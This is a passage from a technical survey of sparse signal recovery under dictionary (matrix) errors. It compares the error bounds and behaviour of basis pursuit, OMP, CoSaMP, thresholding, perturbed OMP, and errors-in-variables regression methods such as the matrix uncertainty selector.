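The theorem limits the distance between two codes but doesn't determine which atoms are active. In the 53 per cent row, the bound for a code with two coefficients of 1 is about 0.74. Moving half of one coefficient onto an inactive atom changes the code by only 0.71, so the theorem permits a false coefficient of 0.5, as large as what remains of the true one, although nothing suggests that this happens often.

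If you had a trustworthy bound B on the distance, you could set every coefficient below B in magnitude to zero. Every remaining coefficient would be nonzero in the true code, and every true coefficient above 2B in magnitude would be kept. This is useless when B is half the length of the code. It would be quite useful if B were 5 per cent of the length, but that figure is only the average error in the simulation, and individual errors can be larger.

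A generous tolerance in basis pursuit acts like a large Lasso penalty and removes false activations, so Herman and Strohmer's remark that basis pursuit never returns a strictly sparse code is too strong. Their practical suggestion to use basis pursuit only to find the support, then refit the coefficients by least squares, still makes sense, although they did not try it.

### Choosing the tolerance

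The proof fails if the tolerance is smaller than the misfit of the true code, because the true code then doesn't satisfy the constraint. When the dictionary is wrong, that misfit includes Ex, whose size is unknown.

The signal 3s₁, coded with the tilted spike, shows what is at stake. Ex has length 0.6, and basis pursuit returns the following codes.

| Tolerance | Tilted spike | w₃ and w₄, each | Distance from the true code |
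|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.54 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 2.48 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 2.41 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.27 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.10 |

At a tolerance of 0.6, the true code just satisfies the constraint, but basis pursuit returns a different code with a smaller sum of absolute coefficients. The false activations disappear at a tolerance of about 0.83, but by then the correct coefficient has shrunk to 2.36. At every tolerance, the solution is at least 0.62 away from the true code.

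Herman and Strohmer avoid the unknown x by setting the tolerance as a fraction of the signal's norm. This requires estimates of ε_K and δ_K, which are impractical to compute exactly. If the columns of E point in random directions and each has norm ε, then Ex has a norm of about ε‖x‖₂. For nearly perpendicular atoms, ‖x‖₂ is close to the signal's norm, so ε times the signal's norm can serve as a rough tolerance. If the errors all point the same way, Ex can be √K times larger, which is a factor of 8 for 64 equal coefficients, and this tolerance would be far too small.

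How much does it cost to set the tolerance too low? Brugiapaglia, Adcock and Archibald (2017), in *Recovery guarantees for compressed sensing with unknown errors*, study basis pursuit when the noise exceeds η. For exactly sparse codes, their bound has the form

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C(η + L · max{‖n‖₂ − η, 0}),

where n is the total noise and C is a constant. For an inexact dictionary, n = e − Ex. The price of underestimating the noise is therefore proportional to the shortfall, multiplied by L.

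The factor L reflects how large a sum of absolute coefficients the dictionary needs to reproduce an arbitrary noise vector. Basis pursuit uses false coefficients to fit any noise the tolerance doesn't absorb, and these stay small if that sum is small. Brugiapaglia and Adcock make this precise and show that L is a constant for Gaussian matrices with at least twice as many columns as rows, so even a tolerance of zero increases the error bound by only a constant factor. Their general result uses only the restricted isometry constant and holds for every code and every noise vector, so the noise may depend on the code, as Ex does.

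For matrices built from random samples of Fourier waves and similar systems, L grows like a power of log n. Brugiapaglia and colleagues list this growth as a limitation, along with two others: the result only covers K up to roughly √n, and its probability of failure isn't negligible. In their experiments with 10-sparse codes and 1,000 atoms, recovery was robust for both Gaussian and Fourier matrices when the tolerance equaled the noise. With a tolerance of zero, Gaussian matrices did much worse than Fourier ones as the number of measurements approached the number of atoms.

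Setting the tolerance η too high also increases the error bound, because η appears in it. The same group used 50 samples to approximate a function of ten variables, with 581 polynomials as atoms, and plotted the error against η. The curve always had a single minimum. When the added noise was weak, guessing η too low was safer than guessing it too high. When the noise was ten times stronger, guessing too low became more harmful.

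One can look for the lowest point by cross-validation, which fits the code to some of the signal's entries and picks the tolerance that best predicts the rest. It came close with weak noise and did slightly worse with strong noise. The authors describe the method as potentially slow or inaccurate and poorly understood in theory. A further worry with a wrong dictionary is that cross-validation scores predictions of the signal, and a code can predict well while being wrong. (Greedy methods such as OMP and CoSaMP, which revises its whole support at every step, can do without a noise estimate but need to know K.)

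### A floor under the error

Upper bounds this loose invite the opposite question of how small the error could possibly be. Tang, Chen and Gu (2013), in *On the Performance Bound of Sparse Estimation with Sensing Matrix Perturbation*, assume that every entry of E is an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ_e. For a fixed code, Ex then behaves like ordinary Gaussian noise whose variance depends on the length of the code, and the total noise in each entry of the signal has variance

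σ_x² = σ_e²‖x‖₂² + σ_n²,

where σ_n² is the variance of the additive noise. Least squares on the correct support has a mean squared error of σ_x² times the trace of (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹, with D_S here the known matrix restricted to the support.

With K = 10 and a 5 per cent matrix error, Tang et al.'s formula gives a relative code error of about 1.5 per cent, while basis pursuit averaged 4.9 per cent in Herman and Strohmer's simulation. Refitting on the support could therefore cut the error by a factor of about three, if basis pursuit finds the support.

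In principle, a method could beat least squares by using the strength of the noise, which depends on x. Unusually strong noise suggests that x has a large norm. Tang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the mean squared error of any unbiased estimator (one that is correct on average) and find that this information lowers the limit by a fraction of at most about 1/K. The gain is negligible for ten active atoms and a small dictionary error.

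That limit only requires the estimator to be unbiased for codes close to the true one, so it barely accounts for the difficulty of finding the support. A stricter limit, for estimators that are unbiased for every K-sparse code, is harder to compute, and Tang and colleagues derive it only for the identity matrix. When the signal is strong, this stricter limit stays close to the known-support limit until σ_e reaches about 1/√K, and then rises because noise alone can look like an active atom. For K equal coefficients of size c, the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ_e c√K, which equals c when σ_e = 1/√K. A stronger signal doesn't help, because the noise grows with it.

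These limits apply only to unbiased estimators. Basis pursuit and the Lasso are biased because they shrink their coefficients, so their mean squared error can be smaller. In one of the paper's simulations, keeping only the largest entry gave an error below the limit when the noise was strong. The limits also assume that K is exactly the number of active atoms. If the code has fewer than K active atoms and the dictionary has many more columns than rows, no unbiased estimator with finite variance exists.

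### When more is known about the error

A bound based only on the size of E has to allow for the worst E of that size. Rotate all the atoms together so that each moves by 20 degrees. The relative error is 0.35, and the inflation formula allows δ̂_2K to rise from 0.1 to nearly 1, although the true value stays at 0.1. (Herman and Strohmer multiply by the rotation on the right, which mixes the atoms and generally does change the constant. Multiplying on the left is what rotates them.)

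A different condition on the dictionary, the null space property, avoids this problem. It requires that, for every nonzero v with Dv = 0 and every set of K positions, the absolute values of v's entries on the set sum to less than those off it. Basis pursuit recovers every K-sparse code from clean data if and only if the dictionary has this property. Aigner-Horev, Hefetz and Trushkin (2025), in *Smoothed analysis in compressed sensing*, point out that multiplying the matrix on the left by any invertible matrix preserves the property, since the solutions of Dv = 0 stay the same. A common rotation or gain therefore preserves it, but changing the lengths of individual atoms can break it. Lu states the stability of basis pursuit using a robust form of the property that allows for noise.

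We can also place the condition directly on D̂, the dictionary we actually have. The ceiling of 0.19 then no longer applies, and we can use any theorem for an exact matrix and bounded noise, with D̂ as the matrix and e − Ex as the noise. This includes newer results such as *Sparse Recovery via ℓ₁²−ηℓ₂² Minimization* (2026), which proves stability for a different penalty but assumes an exact matrix and a known noise bound.

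None of this removes Ex. For the rotated dictionary, the correct constant is 5.53 rather than a meaningless value, but Ex is still 35 per cent as long as the signal, so the bound on the code error is about twice the length of the code. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that adding random entries to a fairly arbitrary matrix almost surely gives it the robust null space property as the dimensions grow. A random error can therefore leave D̂ an excellent dictionary for signals generated by D̂, but our signals are generated by D.

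The size of the problem can also matter. Pezeshki's bounds for a mismatched sparsity model, in *Sense and Sensitivity*, grow linearly with the signal's dimension, whereas the dimension does not appear in C₁. This is because the two analyses measure the dictionary error differently, and a small change to each atom's parameters can produce a large E.

Knowing the form of E helps more than knowing its size. The 2011 paper *Robustly Stable Signal Recovery in Compressed Sensing with Structured Matrix Perturbation* considers errors whose structure is known but whose amounts are not. It shows that if the code is sparse enough, the recovery error can be proportional to the additive noise alone, so the code can be recovered exactly from noiseless data even though the dictionary is wrong.

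## Do greedy methods still choose the right atoms?

OMP chooses atoms one at a time and never removes any. If a dictionary error makes it choose a wrong atom, that atom stays in the fit and changes the residual OMP uses to choose the next atom.

With the exact dictionary of spikes and waves, the signal 3s₁ + 2.9s₂ has inner products of 3 with s₁, 2.95 with w₁ and w₂, and 2.9 with s₂. OMP picks s₁, subtracts it and then finds s₂. If the assumed s₁ is tilted toward s₃, as (0.98, 0, 0.199, 0), its inner product with the signal falls to 2.94, so OMP first picks w₁ or w₂, which are tied.

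The refit gives w₁ a coefficient of 2.95 and leaves the residual (1.525, 1.425, −1.475, −1.475). The best match for this residual is w₂, with an inner product of 2.95, against 1.43 for s₂ and 1.20 for the tilted s₁. OMP ends with a coefficient of 2.95 on both w₁ and w₂, neither of which is in the true code. Checking the residual would not reveal the mistake, because its final length is only 1.7 per cent of the signal's, whereas the correct atoms would have left 14 per cent.

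Errors also build up when every choice is right. Suppose OMP has chosen a set J of correct atoms, and L is the set of active atoms it has yet to find. The residual is

r = Q_J D̂_L x_L − Q_J E x + Q_J e,

where Q_J removes whatever the chosen atoms can represent. The first term involves only the atoms still to be found. The second involves the whole of x, because subtracting a tilted atom leaves behind whatever part of the true atom it missed. OMP has to find the weak atoms underneath the leftovers of the strong ones.

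### A worst-case guarantee for OMP

Ding, Chen and Gu (2011), in *Perturbation Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, give a condition under which OMP makes no wrong choice at all. Let t₀ be the smallest nonzero coefficient in absolute value. For an exactly K-sparse code, define

ε_h = 1.23(ε_K + ε_e)‖x‖₂/(1 − ε_K),

which is an upper limit on the length of the total disturbance e − Ex. OMP finds the whole support in K steps if the assumed dictionary satisfies

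δ̂_(K+1) < (1 − 3ε_h/t₀)/(√K + 1),

and the error of the fitted code is then at most ε_h/√(1 − δ̂_K).

The proof is by induction. Suppose the choices so far are correct and k active atoms remain, and let z be the difference between the true code and the current fit. At least one remaining atom must have an inner product with the residual of about (1 − δ̂)‖z‖₂/√k, because together these atoms account for nearly all of the residual. For an inactive atom, the inner product is at most about δ̂‖z‖₂. The disturbance can lower the first number and raise the second, but the condition ensures that the first stays larger, so the next choice is also correct.

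For ten equal coefficients and no additive noise, the condition allows a restricted isometry constant of 0.240 with an exact dictionary, 0.183 with a 2 per cent dictionary error and 0.123 with 4 per cent. At 7.9 per cent it allows nothing, even if the assumed atoms are perpendicular. With 64 equal coefficients this ceiling drops to 3.3 per cent, which means a cosine similarity above 0.999 for every atom. (The limit for basis pursuit, about 19 per cent, does not depend on K.)

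Ding and colleagues examine how much of this strictness comes from the proof by giving a counterexample, in which K perpendicular atoms have equal coefficients and one extra atom is slightly correlated with each of them. With four coefficients of 1, let the extra atom have an inner product of 0.15 with each active atom, and let a disturbance of length 0.45 point in the one direction perpendicular to all the active atoms. The inner product with the disturbed signal is 1 for each active atom and 1.03 for the extra one, so OMP wrongly selects the extra atom first.

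For large K, the counterexample shows that the limit on δ̂ can hardly be improved when the disturbance is small, though the allowance for the disturbance might be up to three times too strict. The example also shows that errors in unused atoms matter, since the four active atoms are exact and only the extra atom is wrong. This error contributes almost nothing to Ex, but it moves the extra atom closer to the active ones, which makes a greedy method more likely to choose it.

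The limit on δ̂ is looser for codes whose coefficients fall off quickly. If each coefficient is at least twice the next, Ding and colleagues can replace √K in the denominator with a number below √3, however many atoms are active. But ε_h grows with the size of the whole code, while t₀ is its smallest coefficient. For ten coefficients, each half the one before, ‖x‖₂ is 591 times t₀, and the largest dictionary error the condition allows falls from 7.9 to 0.05 per cent.

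### Methods that can drop an atom

CoSaMP can undo a wrong choice. In each round it takes the 2K atoms with the largest inner products with the residual, adds them to its current support and fits all of them together by least squares. It then keeps only the K largest coefficients and computes a new residual.

Herman and Needell show that CoSaMP is stable under dictionary error if

δ_4K ≤ 1.1/(1 + ε_4K)² − 1.

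For an exactly sparse code, CoSaMP's error is then at most a constant times ‖E‖₂^(K)‖Dx‖₂ + ‖e‖₂. The argument is the same as for basis pursuit, except that the condition now keeps δ̂_4K at or below 0.1, as the standard CoSaMP theorem requires. Since δ_4K cannot be negative, the relative dictionary error must be below √1.1 − 1, or about 5 per cent. This limit is stricter than the one for basis pursuit but, unlike the one for OMP, it does not shrink as K grows.

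Like the basis pursuit theorem, this result bounds the coefficient error, not the support itself. But a K-sparse solution that misses an active atom has an error of at least t₀, so a bound below t₀ guarantees the right support.

*Oracle-order Recovery Performance of Greedy Pursuits with Replacement against General Perturbations* (Chen and Gu, 2012) extends the analysis to two related methods. Subspace pursuit adds K atoms per round, compared with 2K in CoSaMP, and refits after discarding. Iterative hard thresholding adds D̂ᵀ(y − D̂x̂) to the current code x̂ and sets all but the K largest entries to zero, with no least-squares fit. The paper's conditions apply to the assumed dictionary, which a user can examine: δ̂_4K ≤ 0.171 for CoSaMP, δ̂_3K ≤ 0.206 for subspace pursuit and δ̂_3K ≤ 0.353 for iterative hard thresholding.

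After enough rounds, each method's error is at most proportional to the combined size of the dictionary error and the additive noise. Least squares on the correct support has an error bound of the same form, hence "oracle-order" in the title. In the worst case, even that fit has an error proportional to ε. For example, if every assumed atom is too long by the same factor, the fitted coefficients are too small by that factor.

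However, the constants differ a lot between algorithms. When the relevant restricted isometry constant is 0.1, the bound multiplies the disturbance by about 2.9 for iterative hard thresholding, 9.9 for subspace pursuit and 15 for CoSaMP, compared with 1.05 for least squares on the correct support. A dictionary error of 5 per cent could then lead to a code error of nearly 80 per cent for CoSaMP.

In Chen and Gu's simulations, which used random 512 × 2,048 matrices and 1,000 trials per setting, recovery error rose almost linearly with the dictionary error. CoSaMP had the largest errors, and least squares on the true support had the smallest. One experiment used codes whose coefficients fall off as 1/i², with 1 per cent errors in both the matrix and the data. Selecting about 20 atoms gave the lowest recovery error. The omitted coefficients then amounted to about 1 per cent of the code, roughly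 the size of the errors in the matrix and data, and trying to recover smaller coefficients made the result worse.

CoSaMP can drop atoms, but this does not help in the example that opened this section. It first fits the tilted s₁, s₂, w₁ and w₂ together and gets coefficients of 0, −0.1, 3 and 3, so it keeps the two waves. When the dictionary is wrong, the atoms that best reproduce the signal in a joint fit may not be the true ones.

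### Random signs and the parameter ν

Worst-case conditions must cover the possibility that every leak points toward the same inactive atom with the same sign. In the earlier example with 64 active atoms and random tilts, no false atom came close to the true ones at cosine similarities of 0.9, even though the guarantee for OMP would require 0.999. Pali and colleagues therefore study typical signals.

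In their model, the support is a set of K atoms chosen uniformly at random. The coefficients have fixed magnitudes c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ c_K and independent signs, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The noise can have any distribution with size ρ and tails no heavier than Gaussian. The dictionary and its error are fixed and can be the worst case that the theorem's conditions allow.

The dictionary error enters through ν, the largest inner product between an assumed atom and an error vector. The term Ex changes the score of an assumed atom d̂_i by the sum of x_j⟨d̂_i, e_j⟩ over the active atoms, where e_j is the error of atom j. Each term is at most ν|x_j|. If all the signs agreed, the sum could reach ν‖c‖₁, which is νK for K coefficients of 1. With random signs the terms partly cancel, and by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sums of independent random terms) the sum is typically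 at most about ν‖c‖₂, or ν√K.

A factor of √(2a ln n) covers the largest sum among all n atoms, where a larger a makes failure less likely. Let μ̂ be the coherence of the assumed dictionary. The condition for thresholding to find ℓ correct atoms is

(1 − γ)/2 ≥ √(2a ln n) · (μ̂‖c‖₂ + ν‖c‖₂ + ρ)/c_ℓ.

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the theorem guarantees that each atom found has a coefficient of at least γc_ℓ. Recovering the whole support corresponds to ℓ = K with γ close to zero. The left side comes from comparing a strong atom's score, which is at least c_ℓ minus the total interference, with a weak or inactive atom's score, which is at most γc_ℓ plus the same interference. The strong atom's score is larger if the interference is below (1 − γ)c_ℓ/2.

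The condition for OMP to choose correctly in its first ℓ steps is

(1 − γ)/2 > μ̂(A + √ℓ B) + (1 + 2ℓμ̂)√(2a ln n) · (ν‖c‖₂ + ρ)/c_ℓ.

A is the largest value, over i up to ℓ, of the sum of the magnitudes from position i onward divided by c_i. B is defined the same way, but with the Euclidean length in place of the sum. Two side conditions require the assumed dictionary to have low coherence and a small spectral norm. They ensure that a random set of K assumed atoms is close enough to perpendicular (δ ≤ ½) for the refit to be stable. The failure probability is at most 220n^(1−a) for OMP and 4n^(1−a) for thresholding.

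The proof for OMP uses the three-part residual given earlier. Pali and colleagues first show that the strongest atom still missing keeps most of its score after the projection. They then bound the interference from the other missing atoms, from Ex and from the noise. The projection can enlarge the interference from Ex and from the noise by a factor of at most 1 + 2ℓμ̂.

If an error points straight at another atom, ν is about ε, but random errors spread over all m dimensions and give a ν of only about ε√(ln n/m). For 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.05ε, so an aligned error can have about twenty times the ν of a random one with the same cosine similarity.

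The random signs matter as much as the random directions. In the earlier example, eight leaks of length 0.436 into the same inactive atom produced a false coefficient of about 3.5. Random signs, with plus and minus equally likely, would reduce its size to about 1.2 on average. If the coefficients can only be positive, as with concentrations or light intensities, the model doesn't apply and the larger figure is possible.

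### Why unequal coefficients start to hurt

With an exact dictionary, OMP benefits from coefficients that differ in size. It finds the strongest atom first and subtracts its contribution completely, which makes the weaker atoms easier to detect. In the condition for OMP, the sums used to compute A and B start at position i because the atoms already found no longer interfere.

The term for the dictionary error contains ‖c‖₂, the norm of the whole code, because part of each atom OMP has already found stays in the residual. OMP has to detect a coefficient as small as c_ℓ among these remainders. The table gives the factors that multiply μ̂ and ν when K = 20 and each coefficient is a fixed fraction of the one before. It omits the factors that involve a and ℓμ̂.

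| Ratio of successive coefficients | OMP: multiplier of μ̂ | OMP: multiplier of ν | Thresholding: multiplier of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 40 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 358 | 358 |

Faster decay reduces the first column by a factor of almost four and raises the second by a factor of 80. With the exact dictionary, ν is zero and only the first column affects OMP. Thresholding has the large multiplier whether or not the dictionary is exact, because it never subtracts anything. It handles unequal coefficients badly even with the exact dictionary, so a wrong dictionary degrades it less.

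With the tilted spike (0.98, 0.199, 0, 0) in the dictionary, OMP correctly picks the tilted spike and then s₃ for the signal 3s₁ + 2s₃. For 30s₁ + 2s₃, it again picks the tilted spike first, but the residual is now (1.19, −5.85, 2, 0). OMP then picks s₂ because the strong atom's leftover along s₂, with magnitude 5.85, is larger than the weak atom's coefficient of 2. With the exact dictionary, OMP finds the right support for both signals.

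### OMP against thresholding

Pali and colleagues tested the comparison on signals of 128 entries. Their 256-atom dictionary combined the 128 spikes with the 128 waves of the discrete cosine transform and had a coherence of about 1/8. They tilted every atom in a random direction, with column distances of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 (cosine similarities of 1, 0.98 and 0.875). The number of active atoms ranged from 2 to 54, and the ratio of successive coefficients from 0.75 to 1. For each combination, they coded 1,000 noiseless signals and measured the share of active atoms that each method found.

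OMP did better than thresholding only when the dictionary error was very small, and its lead disappeared as the error grew. This is a point in favour of thresholding, which needs much less computation. For 64 active atoms, thresholding needs one pass over the dictionary, compared with 64 for OMP.

The experiment supports the general form of the two conditions more than the conditions themselves. The boundaries drawn through the results have a 6 on the left side, where the theorem has at most ½. They also use ν = ε/√m, the typical inner product for a random error rather than the largest. This dictionary fails both side conditions for OMP. Its coherence of 0.125 is well above the permitted 0.045, and its spectral norm is too large even for a single active atom. The errors were also all random, so the experiment doesn't show which method works better when errors tilt atoms toward one another.

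In a second set of experiments, Pali et al. tested OMP and thresholding inside dictionary learning, which alternates between coding the signals with the current atoms and updating the atoms from the codes. They combined the two methods with three update rules, K-SVD, MOD and ITKrM. They used the same true dictionary, six active atoms per signal and 20,000 new signals in every round, and averaged the results over ten runs.

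When learning started with every atom 60 degrees away from its true counterpart, all six combinations recovered the full dictionary. OMP had no advantage in the first few rounds. Without noise, it did better once the learned atoms were very close to the true ones. With noise, the two methods continued to perform nearly equally well.

When learning started from random atoms instead, which is more realistic, thresholding found almost all of the true atoms and OMP did not. The atoms OMP did find were no more accurate than those found by thresholding. Pali and colleagues do not explain why OMP gets stuck. Because the dictionary changes after every round of learning, this result also doesn't show that thresholding codes a signal more accurately than OMP when the dictionary is wrong and fixed. In the experiment with fixed dictionaries, thresholding mostly just caught up with OMP.

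### Letting the chosen atoms move

Teke, Gurbuz and Arikan (2013), in *Perturbed Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, change the atoms as well as the coefficients. Their method works as follows.

1. Choose an atom and refit, as in OMP.
2. Rotate each chosen atom toward the residual, by no more than a set angle.
3. Refit with the rotated atoms. Stop if the residual is within the tolerance, and otherwise choose another atom.

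An atom may rotate by at most half the angle to its nearest neighbour, so two atoms can never turn into each other. The user can set a smaller maximum rotation based on the likely size of the dictionary error. The amount of computation is of the same order as for OMP.

For the signal 3s₁, the residual left after fitting the tilted spike points exactly along the spike's error, so rotating the spike by 11.5 degrees turns it into s₁. The method then returns a coefficient of 3 on that one atom and stops, whereas OMP would go on to add s₂.

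With many active atoms, the residual is a mixture of all their errors, and every atom rotates toward the same mixture. If the coefficients are positive and all the atoms rotate by the same angle φ, the residual disappears when tan φ equals the residual's length divided by the sum of the coefficients. In the example with 64 active atoms and cosines of 0.9, that takes a rotation of only 3.5 degrees, although each atom is 26 degrees off. The cosine between a rotated atom and the true one rises from 0.900 to 0.902. The method therefore accounts for the residual without adding false atoms, but it hardly corrects the atoms.

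This flexibility also makes the angle limit important. If the limit in the same example were 26 degrees, which is the actual size of the error, the first 17 atoms could rotate enough to absorb the rest of the signal, and the method would stop with 47 atoms missing. For K atoms with equal coefficients and random errors, an angle limit equal to the error becomes risky once it exceeds roughly 1/K radians, or 2.4 degrees for 25 atoms. Teke and colleagues note that rotation can shrink the residual even when none of the chosen atoms is correct, though a correct set needs smaller angles.

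The simulations use sums of sinusoids whose sampling times are slightly off because of random clock jitter. In one run with 25 active atoms, OMP returned 167 atoms, while perturbed OMP recovered the sparse code correctly. Across many runs, perturbed OMP had clearly lower coefficient errors and more accurate supports than OMP, CoSaMP and basis pursuit. It also beat sparse total least squares, which estimates the dictionary error together with the code but produced supports that were too large as the number of active atoms grew. The advantage was greatest when the dictionary error outweighed the additive noise. When the noise was larger, the other methods also gave acceptable results.

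The comparison somewhat favored perturbed OMP. All the methods had to reduce the residual to the same small tolerance, which did not account for the dictionary error Ex, so OMP had to keep adding atoms until it had fitted that error too. Perturbed OMP accounted for the error through its angle limits, which Teke et al. calculated from the true size of the jitter. OMP with a tolerance based on the same information would have stopped earlier and activated fewer false atoms, though its coefficients would still have been those of the unrotated atoms.

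## Why does the Lasso select false variables when covariates are noisy, and what corrects it?

A tolerance for the error Ex is hard to set because Ex depends on the unknown code. Statisticians face the same problem in regression when covariates are noisy, and have several ways to correct for it.

The errors-in-variables model is

y = Xθ + ξ, Z = X + Ξ.

Each row might belong to one patient, with the outcome in y, the true values of covariates such as blood pressure and income in X, and additive noise in ξ. The sparse vector θ holds the effect of each covariate. The analyst observes y and Z but not X. In sparse coding terms, X is the dictionary D, Z is the assumed dictionary D̂, Ξ is the dictionary error E and θ is the code, so the multiplicative noise Ex becomes Ξθ. Statisticians write n for the number of rows and p for the number of columns, where signal processing uses m and n.

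### Attenuation

Take a single covariate with variance σ_x², measured with independent errors of variance σ_w². Least squares estimates its coefficient as Σz_iy_i/Σz_i². With many observations, the numerator divided by n approaches θσ_x², because the errors are unrelated to the outcome. The denominator divided by n approaches σ_x² + σ_w². The estimate therefore approaches

θ · σ_x²/(σ_x² + σ_w²).

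This shrinkage toward zero is called attenuation. If σ_x² = 1 and σ_w² = 0.25, a true coefficient of 3 becomes 2.4, however large the sample. The attenuation factor of 0.8 is the square of the cosine between the columns x and z, which is 0.894. With a unit-length atom, the coefficient would shrink by only one factor of the cosine, but here the noise also makes the column longer, which adds the second factor.

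With several covariates, the least squares estimate approaches (Σ_x + σ_w²I)⁻¹Σ_xθ, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the true covariates. Suppose two covariates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, only the first affects the outcome, with θ = (1, 0), and both have measurement errors of variance σ_w² = 0.25. The estimated coefficients approach 0.66 and 0.22. The second covariate gets a nonzero coefficient because it carries information about the first one's true value that the first one's noisy measurement lacks.

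The Lasso excludes the second covariate only if the penalty weight λ is at least 0.44, which cuts the first coefficient to 0.44. Data from more patients doesn't lower this threshold. If the covariates were exact and there were plenty of data, any positive λ would exclude the second covariate.

The Lasso also selects false variables when the covariates are uncorrelated, because some covariates correlate with Ξθ by chance, much as random atoms correlate with the residual left by perturbed atoms. In regression, these chance correlations shrink as n grows.

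(For predicting new outcomes from equally noisy measurements, the attenuated coefficients are the right ones. The trouble starts when someone reads them as effects, or reads the support as a list of causes.)

### Why the true coefficients fail the test

The Dantzig selector, a close relative of the Lasso, minimises ‖θ‖₁ over all θ that satisfy

‖Zᵀ(y − Zθ)/n‖_∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry. No covariate may have an average product with the residual above ε. When Z is exact, the residual of the true θ is just ξ, and an ε of order σ√(log p/n) is enough to keep the true θ in the feasible set, where σ is the standard deviation of ξ.

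When Z is noisy, the true θ instead gives

Zᵀ(y − Zθ)/n = Zᵀξ/n − XᵀΞθ/n − ΞᵀΞθ/n.

The first two terms approach zero as n grows, but the third doesn't, because the diagonal entries of ΞᵀΞ/n are averages of squares and approach σ_w². These entries also inflate the diagonal of ZᵀZ/n, making the matrix about XᵀX/n + σ_w²I. For a coefficient of 3 and an error variance of 0.25, the third term is about 0.75, while ε falls toward zero. With enough data, the true θ is therefore almost certain to violate the constraint.

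In *Sparse Recovery Under Matrix Uncertainty*, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2010) attribute the instability of both the Lasso and the Dantzig selector to this, since the Dantzig selector's feasible set also contains all the Lasso solutions.

### A tolerance that grows with the coefficients

Their remedy, the matrix uncertainty (MU) selector, lets the tolerance depend on the candidate θ. Assume that no entry of Ξ exceeds δ in absolute value. Without additive noise, the selector minimises ‖θ‖₁ subject to

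‖y − Zθ‖_∞ ≤ δ‖θ‖₁.

The true θ always satisfies this constraint because its residual is −Ξθ, and each entry of Ξθ is a sum of coefficients multiplied by numbers no larger than δ in absolute value. The analyst needs to know δ but not the size of the true θ, because the tolerance for each candidate is calculated from that candidate's own coefficients.

With additive noise, the constraint becomes

‖Zᵀ(y − Zθ)/n‖_∞ ≤ (1 + δ)δ‖θ‖₁ + ε.

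The extra factor arises because the columns of Z have a root mean square of at most 1 + δ, assuming those of X have a mean square of 1. The problem is still convex, and it reduces to the Dantzig selector when δ = 0.

For noiseless outcomes, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov prove that the coefficient error is at most 4δ‖θ‖₁/κ. The constant κ measures how well X preserves the length of nearly sparse vectors, and has the same role as the restricted isometry constant in basis pursuit. They also show that, after small coefficients are set to zero, the selector finds the exact support if the covariates have low enough coherence and every true coefficient exceeds a threshold of at least 2δ‖θ‖₁. For s equal coefficients, this requires δ < 1/(2s), so δ must be below 5 per cent for ten variables.

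The matrix-error part of these bounds does not depend on the sample size n, because the proof allows Ξ to be any fixed matrix with small entries, and the errors in such a matrix need not average out.

### The censored-matrix experiment

To test the MU selector, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov generated 100 × 500 matrices of Gaussian entries and clipped the entries to the range [−0.9, 0.9], which changed about 37 per cent of them. The nonzero coefficients were all 0.5, and the additive noise was very small. They ran 100 simulations for each number of true variables, with δ = 0.1 for the MU selector. The table gives the average number of variables each method kept and the number of runs in which it selected exactly the right set.

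| True variables | Lasso keeps | Dantzig selector keeps | MU selector keeps | MU selector exact | Thresholded Lasso exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2 | 56.9 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 68.8 | 2.0 | 100 | 77 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 73.8 | 3.0 | 98 | 25 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 5.1 | 95 | 0 |
| 10 | 98.0 | 87.7 | 10.3 | 14 | 0 |

The Lasso keeps almost as many variables as there are observations, but with one true variable, nearly all of their coefficients are tiny. The last column shows the results after setting every coefficient below 0.1 to zero, which recovers the single true variable every time. Rosenbaum and Tsybakov chose this threshold as 20 per cent of the true coefficient, which is unknown in practice. Even with this threshold, the Lasso fails in most runs once there are three true variables.

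With ten true variables, the MU selector keeps about ten, of which only eight are correct on average. Its squared coefficient error is 1.39, compared with 0.72 for the Lasso and 2.5 for an estimate of all zeros. The tolerance grows with ‖θ‖₁, so ten variables cause much more shrinkage than one. Lowering δ to 0.01 reduces the squared error to 0.31, but the selector then keeps 32 variables and never recovers the exact set.

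When there are more covariates than observations, the MU selector's solution is also a solution of the Dantzig selector with a larger fixed tolerance. The MU selector adds a rule for setting that tolerance, so the form of the constraint matters less in this comparison than it appears to. The competing methods in this comparison used settings that ignored the matrix error, and a Lasso with a heavier penalty would have kept far fewer variables.

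The experiment also lies outside the theorem. Clipping changes the largest entries by more than 3, so a δ of 0.1 isn't a bound on the error. It is a tuning parameter, which Rosenbaum and Tsybakov picked by plotting the number of selected variables against δ and taking values where the curve goes flat. (They also restricted the coefficients to be non-negative, but report that this doesn't explain the results.)

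Clipping always pulls entries toward zero, so the error it introduces isn't independent noise. Independent noise would shrink the least-squares estimate, but clipping inflates it, to about 0.70 for a true coefficient of 0.5. At δ = 0.1, the selector's shrinkage brings this down to about 0.55. Part of the selector's accuracy with one true variable therefore arises because its shrinkage happens to offset the inflation from clipping.

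A second experiment replaced a random 10 per cent of the entries with zeros, as if the data were missing. With one true variable, the selector at δ = 0.1 kept 1.9 variables on average and found the exact set in 61 of 100 runs. The thresholded Lasso again found it in all 100.

### Subtracting the bias

If the error variance is known, there is no need to widen the tolerance to cover the inflated diagonal, because the analyst can subtract it. Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2011), in *Improved Matrix Uncertainty Selector*, do this with a compensated selector, whose constraint is

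‖Zᵀ(y − Zθ)/n + D̂θ‖_∞ ≤ μ‖θ‖₁ + τ.

Here D̂ is a diagonal matrix of estimated error variances, one for each covariate, not a dictionary. The added term cancels the part of ΞᵀΞθ/n that doesn't average out. The remainder is random fluctuation, so μ and τ can shrink like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound on the coefficient error then shrinks at the same rate.

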